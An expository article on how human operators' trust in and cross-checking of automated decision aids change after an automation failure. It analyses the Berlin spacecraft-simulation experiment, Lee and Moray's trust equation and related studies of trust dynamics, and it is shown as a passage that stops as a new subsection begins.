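# Trust and cross-checking after an automation failure: why trust can recover while checking does not return to its earlier level

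## Trust, reliance and checking

An automated aid is a system that gives its user a diagnosis, a warning or a recommendation, or that carries out part of a task. Examples include autopilots, alarms, navigation systems, diagnostic software and chatbots. An automation failure occurs when an aid gives wrong output or misses something it should report. After a failure, users tend to trust the aid less, and they may check it more. These two changes do not always wear off together once the aid works correctly again. In an experiment that a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology published in 2010, and more fully in 2012, trust recovered slowly over a run of correct diagnoses, while checking stayed close to its maximum.

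In that experiment, an operator supervises the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. When something breaks, a red alarm comes on and a diagnostic aid names the fault. If the operator confirms the diagnosis, the aid carries out the repair. The operator can also check the diagnosis first by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph. Each click opens a reading for ten seconds, and for most faults two to four readings are enough to check the diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation in detail.

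Suppose the aid, which has been right every time so far, diagnoses a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal. The operator opens the flow meter and finds the flow far too low, so the diagnosis is wrong. If the operator had confirmed it, the alarm would have stayed red, and the operator would have had to run the affected subsystem by hand until the correct repair was complete.

A few minutes later the alarm comes on again, with a new diagnosis. The operator may now feel less sure of the aid, and may open more readings before confirming the diagnosis or ignore the aid and work out the fault alone. After another ten or twenty correct diagnoses, some of these changes may have faded and others may not. To tell which, we have to distinguish how the operator feels about the aid from what the operator does.

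### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, provides the dominant definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that people do not need trust where nothing is uncertain or nothing is at stake, because they have certainty and control.

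Lee and See use "attitude" in a technical sense taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The spacecraft operator might believe that the aid is right nine times in ten, therefore feel fairly comfortable with it, intend to accept its next diagnosis, and then click to confirm. Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also shape the intention. An operator may also trust an aid and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

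The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust instead as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) note in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that many questionnaires mix items about the attitude with items about the intention. People who say they are willing to depend on an aid without monitoring it have already said something about their checking, so a scale with such items will tend to make trust and checking look more closely related than they are. The attitude definition leaves open whether the two change together.

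### Reliance and checking as behaviour

Reliance is behaviour that depends on the aid, such as using it, following its advice or leaving it unchecked. Researchers usually describe faulty reliance as misuse or disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is rejecting an aid that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

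*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who make decisions with AI advice, uses a two-part definition of appropriate reliance: a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and acts on the difference. How often someone agrees with an aid is therefore a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate aid will perform well but still be unable to say which answers were wrong.

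Checking (also called cross-checking or verification) means looking up independent information to test the aid's output before acting on it. A record of decisions often doesn't show whether an operator checked. For example, suppose two operators receive the same correct diagnosis, and one opens every relevant reading before confirming it while the other confirms it at once. Both have followed the aid and made the same decision. They differ only in information sampling, meaning which items of information each one opened or looked at.

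The Berlin group turned information sampling into a score, which they call automation verification information sampling, or AVIS:

AVIS = necessary items opened before the decision ÷ items necessary to test the diagnosis

An operator who opens three of the four readings that a full test requires scores 75%. Because the score counts clicks, it shows that the operator opened a reading but not whether they took it in. The group also measured the time between the alarm and each operator's decision. This is a looser measure of checking, since an operator can be slow for other reasons.

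### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means checking or monitoring an aid less than some stated standard requires, though how much checking is enough is disputed. The idea comes from supervisory work, in which a person watches a process that runs by itself. The usual example is a pilot who relies so heavily on the autopilot that monitoring lapses.

Automation bias is a related idea from research on decision aids. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in the 1990s for cases in which people let an aid's output replace their own search for information and their own weighing of it. It shows itself in two kinds of error:

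- A commission error is following an aid's advice when it is wrong. The spacecraft operator commits one by confirming the false nitrogen diagnosis.
- An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning. If a valve leaks, no alarm comes on and the operator for that reason does nothing, the error is one of omission.

Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, between 21% and 75% of participants made a commission error, meaning they followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Some people make this error because they never look at the contrary evidence, while others look at it and discount it in favour of the aid. Those who never look behave just like complacent monitors, and this overlap led researchers to link commission errors with complacency.

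Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the aid for their attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it.

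Complacency leads to an error only when the aid fails and the operator has skipped the check that would have caught the failure. As long as the aid is right, an operator who confirms every diagnosis without reading it makes no mistakes, and may well finish sooner than a careful colleague.

### Why the attitude and the behaviour need separate measures

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so Kohn and colleagues treat it as a latent variable that has to be inferred. They match questionnaires and physiological recordings to the attitude of trust, and records of conduct to trusting behaviour. Using either kind of measure in place of the other can lead to mistakes. Stites and colleagues observe that a person who thinks a system highly trustworthy and a person who does not can make the same decision to rely on it. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show which view a person holds. Raees and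 Papangelis make a similar point about people who do not trust a system much but may have to rely on it anyway.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes a generally positive correlation between trust and reliance whose strength varies widely. The background to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites some studies that found a strong relationship between self-reported trust and behaviour, and others that found a gap. In one of the latter, by Schmitt and colleagues, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot. That study gave rise to the phrase "trust reliance paradox". In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students gave human teaching staff more credibility than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from asking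 a person. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of chatbot users, found no detectable correlation between trust and verification.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures used. Stites and colleagues compare two studies of automated vehicles. In one, people watched an automated parking system for longer when they reported trusting it less, so gaze and ratings agreed. In the other, people rode in a self-driving golf cart, and their ratings, behaviour and heart rate showed little agreement. Eye movements follow attention from moment to moment, whereas heart rate changes over tens of seconds and also responds to stress and workload. Two measures can therefore differ because the things they measure have diverged, or only because one measure is slower or less specific than the other. The same doubt applies to any claim that trust recovered while checking did not. *From Trust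 in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends collecting ratings and behaviour together, which is a sensible precaution. If researchers do so repeatedly, with the same people on the same task, they can compare how the two change over time.

### Two feedback loops

Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model describes how complacency and automation bias grow and shrink with experience. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the aid influence how much attention the person gives to the aid's output and to the evidence for or against it. When attention drops, the person checks less, or looks at the readings without really processing them. Whether harm follows depends on whether the aid is wrong. The outcome then affects how the person acts later through two feedback loops, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, and later Manzey and colleagues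 describe step by step.

The positive loop begins when the aid gives a series of valid diagnoses and the operator's trust rises. The operator then puts less effort into cross-checks. Because the aid is still right, skipping checks does no harm, and the effort saved encourages the operator to check even less. Manzey and colleagues compare the result to what other researchers call learned carelessness. The loop is "positive" in the engineering sense that it amplifies itself, which need not be good. The more reliable the aid, the longer operators can skip checks without consequences. Lee and See describe a similar circle, in which people monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur.

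The negative loop begins when the aid fails. The operator then trusts it less, becomes less complacent and checks more thoroughly. This presumably happens only if the operator notices the failure. Operators in the spacecraft task almost certainly do, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. In work where the consequences of a wrong answer appear weeks later, or never, the positive loop could continue despite many errors.

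Parasuraman and Manzey left the relative strength of the loops to later research. Before their experiment, the Berlin group expected the negative loop to have much stronger effects. They based this on earlier work on trust, especially a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray in which even a single failure considerably reduced operators' trust.

In the model's positive loop, correct output raises trust, and higher trust lowers checking. If output affects checking only through trust, an operator whose trust has fully recovered after a failure should also have gone back to checking less. An operator who trusts the aid again but still checks everything would show that the failure had a lasting effect on behaviour that the trust rating does not measure.

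### Four courses after a failure

Imagine that the aid fails once and then works correctly for a long time. Trust and checking could follow at least four courses.

After a failure, trust ratings and the clicks that measure checking may both return to their earlier levels. The operator is wary for a while, but correct diagnoses accumulate and the positive loop takes over again. We would expect this if checking were simply an expression of distrust.

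Trust may return after a failure while checking stays raised. Reichenbach and colleagues reported this pattern, in which the operator gives the aid a good rating again but still opens the readings before each confirmation. A failure lowers trust but raises checking, or keeps it from slipping, so a "return" would mean a rise in trust and a fall in checking. To say that checking does not return therefore means that it does not fall back to a laxer level and that complacency stays low. The laxer level can be the person's own before the failure, or that of comparable people who have seen no failure. The Berlin comparison is of the second kind, since the failure came at the very start of the session.

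Operators may start checking less before their trust returns. In this case, the operator still says that the aid is doubtful but has gone back to confirming its diagnoses with few readings or none. Opening readings takes time that other tasks need, while continuing to doubt the aid takes no effort. The people Raees and Papangelis mention, who rely on a system they do not trust much, are in a similar position. A supervisor who looked only at trust ratings would think this operator more careful than the click record shows.

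Finally, the person may stop consulting the aid. Lee and See explain that this can sustain itself because people are unlikely to use a system they distrust, and if they don't use it they learn little about what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. How hard it is for trust to recover depends on the kind of aid. If an aid displays a diagnosis at every alarm, even an operator who ignores it can later notice that it was right, whereas an operator can see how well an aid controls a pump only while someone lets it run the pump. Measures of checking can also mislead in this case, because an operator who has given up on the aid may open every reading on the panel to find the fault unaided, and will then score as high on information sampling as someone who checks the aid's diagnoses thoroughly.

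## The experiment in which trust recovered and checking stayed high

Reichenbach and colleagues first reported the Berlin experiment in a short conference paper, and Manzey and colleagues reported it again as the second of two experiments in the journal article. Both papers describe 88 engineering students (65 men and 23 women, with a mean age of 24) and give the same averages and test statistics, so they represent one result, not a result and its replication. The conference paper gives more detail on the training and the non-significant tests, while the article gives the wording of the trust question and the size of each group.

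### Training and task

Each student came to the laboratory on three days and received €70. On the first day they spent about four hours learning to run the spacecraft simulation, AutoCAMS, and practised diagnosing and managing seven kinds of fault by hand. On the second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed went on to the experiment. Everyone in the final sample could therefore diagnose the faults unaided, so anyone who skipped a check probably didn't do so because they didn't know how to check.

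The students first encountered the diagnostic aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), on the third day. The researchers had built three versions and used the most automated one, which also stabilised the affected subsystem during the repair. Confirming a diagnosis took one click, whereas checking it took several and took time away from two side tasks. The students had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click as fast as possible on a "communication link" icon that appeared at random about twice a minute.

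AFIRA made no mistakes in a short practice trial. The researchers still told every student that its reliability was high but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. A student who skipped a check was therefore departing from an explicit instruction, not only making a personal judgement about how much care was worthwhile. The warning probably also increased checking among all the students, including those who never saw the aid fail until the end.

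### The schedule of failures

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. The groups differed in whether AFIRA failed on the first fault of the session and in how many correct diagnoses came before a final failure.

| Group | Failure on the first fault | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5 | One 30-minute block |
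| 2 | Yes | 5 | One 30-minute block |
| 3 | No | 20 | Four 30-minute blocks |
| 4 | Yes | 20 | Four 30-minute blocks |

Correct diagnoses came five to a block, or about one every six minutes. The researchers told all four groups to expect five blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end. In every group, the simulation stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The researchers included that diagnosis to see who would follow it, and students who had already seen a failure did so less often.

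The evidence on how trust and checking change over time comes only from the two groups with long sessions, 44 people in all. Group 4 is the early-failure group. Group 3 is the failure-free group, whose members saw only correct diagnoses until the last event. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so a reliable difference between them before the last event can be attributed to the early failure.

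### How the researchers measured trust and checking

To measure trust, the researchers asked "How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?" The students answered on a 10-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". The researchers hid this question in an 18-item questionnaire so that the students would not guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers to fit. Other items covered the oxygen, nitrogen and other subsystems and asked for estimates of reliability. The students filled in the questionnaire before each block and again at the end of the session.

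A single question is quick to answer but open to interpretation. Because the question was in the past tense, students could have rated the block they had just finished instead of how they felt at that moment. If so, the early failure would have affected the rating after the first block much more than the rating after the second, which contained only correct diagnoses. Part of the recovery in trust would then have come from students rating a different period.

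The main measure of checking was the AVIS score. The researchers worked out in advance which items each diagnosis required. The simplest faults required two readings, and those of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest required two readings plus two control actions to distinguish between two faults with similar symptoms. Only steps taken between the alarm and the decision counted, so opening a tank reading after confirming the repair, or monitoring the system while no alarm was on, did not affect the score.

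The article distinguishes these *necessary* items from a larger set of *relevant* ones, which are useful for testing a diagnosis but not all essential. The researchers report a score for relevant items in the first experiment, but only the score for necessary items in the experiment with the early failure.

The second measure was the time from alarm to decision, which the researchers call verification time.

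### What happened to trust

After the practice trial, both groups had similarly high trust in AFIRA. Their ratings then changed in different ways, which we can compare, using the published descriptions, with the number of correct diagnoses each group had seen since practice.

| Time of rating | Correct diagnoses so far | Early-failure group | Failure-free group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 0 | High | High |
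| After block 1 | 5 | Well below its starting level | Rising |
| After block 2 | 10 | Recovering | Rising |
| After block 3 | 15 | Back to about its starting level, but below the failure-free group | Above its starting level |
| End of session, after the final failure | 20 | Considerably lower again | Slightly below its starting level |

The researchers tested these ratings with an analysis of variance, which assesses whether averages differ by more than chance would produce. The groups differed overall (F(1,41) = 4.62, p < .04), ratings changed over the session (F(4,164) = 10.43, p < .001), and they changed differently in the two groups (F(4,164) = 5.56, p < .001). Judging by the numbers in brackets after each F, the trust analysis covered 43 of the 44 students.

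Participants first rated AFIRA after the early failure at the end of the block, when the aid had been right five times in a row. Trust was still clearly down, and it may have been lower immediately after the failure. Reichenbach and colleagues also note that the second failure reduced trust less than the first. If they mean the early-failure group's own first drop, the comparison understates the difference, because trust had five correct diagnoses in which to recover before it was measured.

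According to both papers, about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the early failure, but the rating schedule suggests a lower figure. Ratings came after 0, 5, 10 and 15 correct diagnoses. The next came after both the twentieth correct diagnosis and the second failure, so the early-failure group never rated its trust after 20 correct diagnoses alone. Both papers describe trust as recovering across the second and third blocks, and the third block ended with the fifteenth correct diagnosis. If trust was back at its starting level by then, about 15 correct diagnoses were enough. The figure of 20 may simply be the number of correct diagnoses between the two failures.

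Even after the correction, the result is lopsided, because one failure undid as much trust as roughly 15 successes rebuilt. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people adjust their trust from moment to moment, cites the experiment as earlier evidence that failures change trust more than successes do.

### What happened to checking

The researchers calculated the checking scores only from faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, so the scores measure how thoroughly people checked the aid when it was right. The early-failure group opened 97.4% of the necessary items, and the failure-free group opened 92.0%. The people who had seen a failure were therefore less complacent than those who had not, and they remained less complacent.

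The difference between the groups was statistically significant (F(1,42) = 6.82, p < .02). Checking did not change significantly from block to block (F(3,126) = 1.11), and there was no sign that the groups changed differently over the four blocks (F < 1). The early-failure group did not relax towards the level of the failure-free group, which itself did not become measurably laxer as the correct diagnoses accumulated.

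The difference is small in absolute terms. If a typical diagnosis required checking three items, the 20 correct diagnoses in a session would require 60 checks. The average student would then have skipped between one and two of them in the early-failure group and about five in the failure-free group, a gap of roughly three clicks in two hours. The relative difference looks larger, since the early-failure group skipped only about a third as many checks. Manzey and colleagues write that almost all the participants without failure experience neglected some verification, so the omissions in that group apparently didn't come from just a few careless people.

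The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how precisely the experiment measured this gap. In a comparison of two groups, F is the square of the difference divided by its standard error, so:

standard error ≈ 5.4 ÷ √6.82 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 5.4 ± (2.02 × 2.1) ≈ 1 to 10 percentage points

The interval is approximate because scores clustered near 100% do not follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes. It suggests that the early failure affected checking, but the size of the effect could be anything from trivial to quite noticeable.

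Verification time did not differ significantly between the groups (F < 1), but three additional readings would hardly affect it. Even if each took five seconds, they would add less than a second to the average diagnosis, and students using the same version of the aid in the article's first experiment took about 21 seconds to reach a decision. The result does count against a larger change, because people should have been slower if the early failure had led them to study every reading closely for the rest of the session.

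### What the researchers concluded

Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust recovered, whereas checking "persisted at a nearly perfect level". They inferred that the negative feedback loop, in which failures make people less complacent, is "more enduring on the behavioral level than on the subjective trust level". The 2012 article repeats this conclusion almost word for word.

The researchers write that regaining the initial level of trust "was not reflected" in cross-checking, meaning that participants did not become complacent again when their trust recovered.

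Their conclusion contains two claims. The first is that an early failure made people check more thoroughly for the rest of the session, and random assignment and the steady gap between the groups support it well. The second is that the effect on checking outlasted the effect on trust. Because this claim compares two effects, it requires much more evidence.

### Two different standards of recovery

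The researchers used different comparisons for trust and checking. They concluded that trust recovered because the early-failure group's ratings returned to where they had been before the first block. To conclude that checking did not return to a laxer level, they compared this group with the failure-free group.

Trust had not fully recovered either when compared with the failure-free group's. According to the article, the early-failure group's ratings "never reached the level of the other group's ratings". As the early-failure group's trust climbed back to its starting level, the failure-free group's trust rose above its own. At the end of the third block, the early-failure group still trusted the aid less than the failure-free group did and checked it more. By this comparison, the early failure was still affecting both trust and checking.

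That remaining gap in trust could be rational. At the fifteenth correct diagnosis, the early-failure group had seen AFIRA get 15 out of 16 faults right, while the failure-free group had seen it get 15 out of 15. Someone judging the aid only on its record in the session would also have rated it slightly lower after an early failure. Requiring the groups to match may be too strict a test of whether trust has recovered, though it is also a strict test for checking.

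In the early-failure group, average trust changed and average checking did not. A defender of the original conclusion could argue that the shape of these curves matters more than the final gap, but the published tests do not establish that the two measures behaved differently. The significant interaction for trust covers all five ratings, including one from before the early failure, when the groups were alike, and one from after the final failure, when both had just seen the aid go wrong. That interaction could arise even if the gap between the groups stayed the same from the end of the first block to the end of the third. A test of only the three middle ratings would be more direct, but neither paper reports one.

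The papers also do not report whether individual students' trust correlated with their checking. The group's average trust rose while its average AVIS score stayed the same, but this does not show that the students whose trust recovered most were still checking everything. Some students may have regained their trust and checked a little less while others stayed wary and thorough, which would produce much the same averages.

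### A score with little room to move

The early-failure group averaged 97.4%, less than three points below the maximum. Once people open every necessary item, the score cannot reflect any further increase in care, and it may not reflect a decrease either. For example, a student might react to the early failure by opening eight readings for a fault that requires three, then an hour later open only four, including the three required. The student is checking less but would score 100% on AVIS both times.

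This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the article's first experiment, the score for relevant items fell over successive blocks while the score for necessary items stayed at around 93.5%. The experiment with the early failure reports the necessary-items score, which had not reflected that decline in checking. Broader scores can leave more room for change. In an earlier study with a version of the same simulation, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people opened only about 60% of the relevant items on average.

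The failure-free group came to trust AFIRA more over the first three blocks, which should have started the positive loop and reduced their checking. However, their AVIS scores showed no detectable reduction. Trust rose while checking stayed unchanged in both groups. The early-failure group's results alone therefore cannot establish that memory of the failure kept checking high as trust returned, because the same rise in trust had no visible effect on checking among people who had no such memory.

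Reichenbach and colleagues write that both feedback loops determined the level of complacency. The checking data show at most the negative loop. A more cautious reading is that the early failure led people to adopt a slightly stricter checking routine, and that both groups then kept their routines. The strict instruction and intensive training would have helped them do so. On this reading, the failure still had a lasting effect, but not because the negative loop outweighed the positive one.

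The lack of a significant interaction is also only weak evidence that the gap stayed constant. The gap averaged about five points, give or take several points, and could have shrunk somewhat over the four blocks without the experiment detecting the change. A study to show that carefulness does not fade would need more participants, or a score on which they were not already close to perfect.

### Nothing to compare with before the failure

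The early failure was the first event of the run, so there is a trust rating from before it but no measure of checking. The students had used AFIRA in the practice trial, but neither paper reports how thoroughly they checked it there. It is therefore impossible to tell how much any student's checking rose after the failure, or whether it later moved back towards its earlier level.

The failure-free group partly fills the gap. Because assignment was random, its score is a reasonable estimate of how the early-failure group would have behaved if the aid had been right from the start. It also helps show whether the failure raised checking or only kept it from declining. If the failure-free group had begun near 97% and drifted down, the failure would have prevented a decline. Its score showed no significant trend, so the data fit better with a difference that was present from early on. This inference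 is tentative, for the same reasons that the flat scores are hard to interpret in general.

Even with a control group, the experiment does not show how checking changes when an aid fails after people have come to rely on it. The early-failure group had seen AFIRA work only in a short practice trial before it got its first real diagnosis wrong, so these people formed their working habits with the failure already in mind. The same failure could have a stronger or weaker effect on someone whose habits formed while confirming hundreds of correct diagnoses. The failure-free group did experience a failure after 20 correct diagnoses, and its trust fell sharply, but the simulation ended there, so we don't know how its members would have checked later diagnoses.

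### How long the effect lasted

Manzey and colleagues report that the effect on checking persisted across the entire experiment, which consisted of four half-hour blocks with breaks of about three minutes between them. They acknowledge that effects of this kind usually develop over months and years at work, and that they had to imitate that development in the laboratory within a couple of hours. They say it is difficult to judge how this affected the strength of what they observed.

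Because the simulation compressed time, it also cannot show whether carefulness wears off with the number of correct diagnoses or as the memory of the failure fades. The 20 correct diagnoses took about two hours, so the early failure was still recent and only a modest number of successes had followed it. An operator who receives one diagnosis a week would need almost five months to see 20. That operator might still be checking thoroughly at the end of those months if carefulness depends on the number of correct diagnoses, but the effect could be gone after a handful of diagnoses if it depends on memory of the failure.

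## How trust falls after a failure and recovers

In the 1992 experiment on which the Berlin group had based its expectations, Lee and Moray tracked people's trust in an automatic pump through two breakdowns. They also derived an equation that predicts each trust rating from the one before it. We can use it to calculate how far trust should fall after a fault of a given size and how soon it should return.

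### A faulty pump and an equation for trust

Participants in Lee and Moray's experiment ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that they completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose mildly while the pumps worked. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately, and trust dropped steeply both times. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the fault lasted a single trial on one day and every trial on another.

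Nobody explained the faults, so participants could judge the pump only by how it performed. Lee and Moray also told them to assess the plant's predictability and dependability alongside their trust. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this instruction led people to tie their trust ratings closely to the plant's performance.

Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series model to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give all its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

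T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust on the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust on the previous trial. F is the size of the fault, which is 0 when the pump works and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when its output is off by 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. P is the joint performance of the operator and the automation, as a percentage of the best possible. The full model also has a random error term for variation the other terms don't explain.

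The first term carries 57% of the previous rating over into the new one, so trust changes gradually. If conditions stay the same, each trial closes 43% of the gap between the current rating and the level at which trust would settle.

In the equation, a fault of size 4 lowers trust by about 3 points on the trial when it happens (0.740 × 4). The next trial adds back about 1.2 points (0.296 × 4), whether or not the pump has been repaired. If the fault continues, a new 3-point deduction outweighs this addition. Each extra percentage point of performance raises trust by 0.062 at once, but about a fifth of that gain disappears on the following trial.

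Suppose performance is steady at 75% and trust has settled at 8.5 when a fault of size 4 occurs on trial 1.

| Trial | Fault on trial 1 only, performance unchanged | Fault on trial 1 only, performance drops to 60% for that trial | Fault on every trial, performance unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
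| 5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

After a one-trial fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial and the rest returns gradually over several more. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards about 4.4 and stays there unless performance improves. The equation produces this difference between single and repeated failures without a special rule for repeated ones.

Recovery in these examples takes a handful of trials, but the early-failure group in Berlin needed about 15 correct diagnoses. The counts are hard to compare because a trial at the plant and a diagnosis on the spacecraft involve different amounts of experience.

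Lee and Moray's software tested whether events from two or more trials back improved the equation's predictions, and Raeth and Reising report that these earlier events did not. In the equation, a past failure can therefore affect trust only through the rating it left behind. Once that rating has recovered, the equation gives the same predictions for the operator as for someone who never saw a fault.

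Later work supports the general shape of this curve. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) compares two descriptions of how supervisors' trust responds to a system's performance. The simpler one, in which trust closes a fixed share of the remaining gap at each step, was a reasonable approximation. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. A model that took account of the order of the trials predicted trust better for people whose searchers changed capability from trial to trial than for people whose searchers changed only between long blocks.

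A linear equation can also predict trust beyond the end of the rating scale. With performance steady at 90%, Lee and Moray's equation settles at 10.3 on a scale that ends at 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) points out that such predictions have to be cut off at the end of the scale. Its model, in which trust levels off as experience accumulates, predicted people's ratings more accurately.

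### Why a failure outweighs a success

Failures were rare in both the pump experiment and the Berlin experiment, so people might have reacted strongly only because a failure was unusual. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, X. Jessie Yang and two colleagues tested what happens when an aid fails often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 recognition trials, each pairing a picture from the series with a new one. On every trial, the person chose a picture, saw which one the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The person then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

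Yang and colleagues had participants rate their trust after every trial, so they could measure how much each recommendation changed it. They sorted the changes by whether the participant's first choice, the aid's recommendation and the participant's final choice were correct. Two of the combinations happened too rarely to analyse.

| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
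|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest comparison is between trials that differ only in what the aid recommended. When the person was right both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. When the person was wrong both times, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6. One failure therefore lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it, even for people who saw the aid fail regularly. The losses varied widely between people, with a standard deviation about as large as the average loss.

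The loss of trust also depended on the final outcome. People who gave up a right answer because of the aid's bad advice lost 5.0 points of trust, while those who kept their right answer lost 3.7, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. A user who catches an aid's mistakes in time may therefore keep more trust in it than one who acts on them.

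A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's own first choice had been wrong, but by only 1.2 points when it had been right. After an incorrect recommendation, trust fell somewhat more among people whose first choice had been right (5.0 points) than among those whose first choice had been wrong (4.2 points), but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .07).

From these averages we can estimate how reliable an aid must be for trust to hold steady. Gains and losses balance when:

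share of correct recommendations = loss per failure ÷ (loss per failure + gain per success)

The two like-for-like comparisons suggest that gains and losses of trust balance when 72% or 76% of recommendations are correct. Below about three in four, the losses should outweigh the gains and trust should drift downwards. After the fortieth trial, average trust was 57 with the 70% reliable aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the individual changes, so trust in the less reliable aids apparently ended lower because they failed more often.

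#### Surprise as an explanation

The imbalance between losses and gains may look like an emotional overreaction, but a quite ordinary way of learning would also produce it. Suppose a person estimates that the aid is right with probability p. After each success they raise the estimate by a fixed fraction k of its distance from 1, and after each failure they lower it by the same fraction of its distance from 0:

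rise after a success = k × (1 − p)

fall after a failure = k × p

fall ÷ rise = p ÷ (1 − p)

If someone expects the aid to be right 75% of the time, a failure changes their estimate of its reliability three times as much as a success does. If they expect it to be right 15 times out of 16, a failure changes the estimate 15 times as much. Successes change it only a little because the person expected them. These ratios are close to those in the recognition task and the Berlin experiment.

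Two findings suggest that surprise is only part of the explanation. The rule predicts a ratio of about 2 to 1 for an aid that people know to be 70% reliable and 9 to 1 for one they know to be 90% reliable, yet Yang and colleagues detected no effect of reliability on the changes they measured. The other finding concerns the "perfect automation schema", a tendency to think of automation as infallible. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a complacency questionnaire, divides this schema into high expectations of automation's performance and an all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In the earlier research it cites, only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust declined after errors. If surprise were the main cause, high expectations should have predicted the decline too. Some people may instead treat a single error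 as evidence that the machine is broken.

#### Failures early and late in a run

Trust also tends to stabilise as a person gains experience with the same aid. Yang and colleagues describe a computational model in which trust follows a Beta distribution. This works like keeping two tallies, one of successes and one of failures. Average trust is the successes' share of the total.

Suppose the tallies start at 8 and 2, which puts trust at 80%. Each success adds 1 to the first tally, and each failure adds 3 to the second. A failure at the very start lowers trust by 18 points, from 80% to 62%. The same failure after 20 successes lowers trust by only 8 points, from 93% to 85%, because it is weighed against a longer record.

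In this example, one failure and 20 successes bring trust to 85% in any order. The model therefore predicts that an early failure will lower trust more than a later one when it happens, but will not leave trust lower in the end.

### Errors by human and artificial advisers

If people expect perfection from machines but not from each other, they should forgive a human adviser more easily than an automated one. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the advice they received came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. It was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

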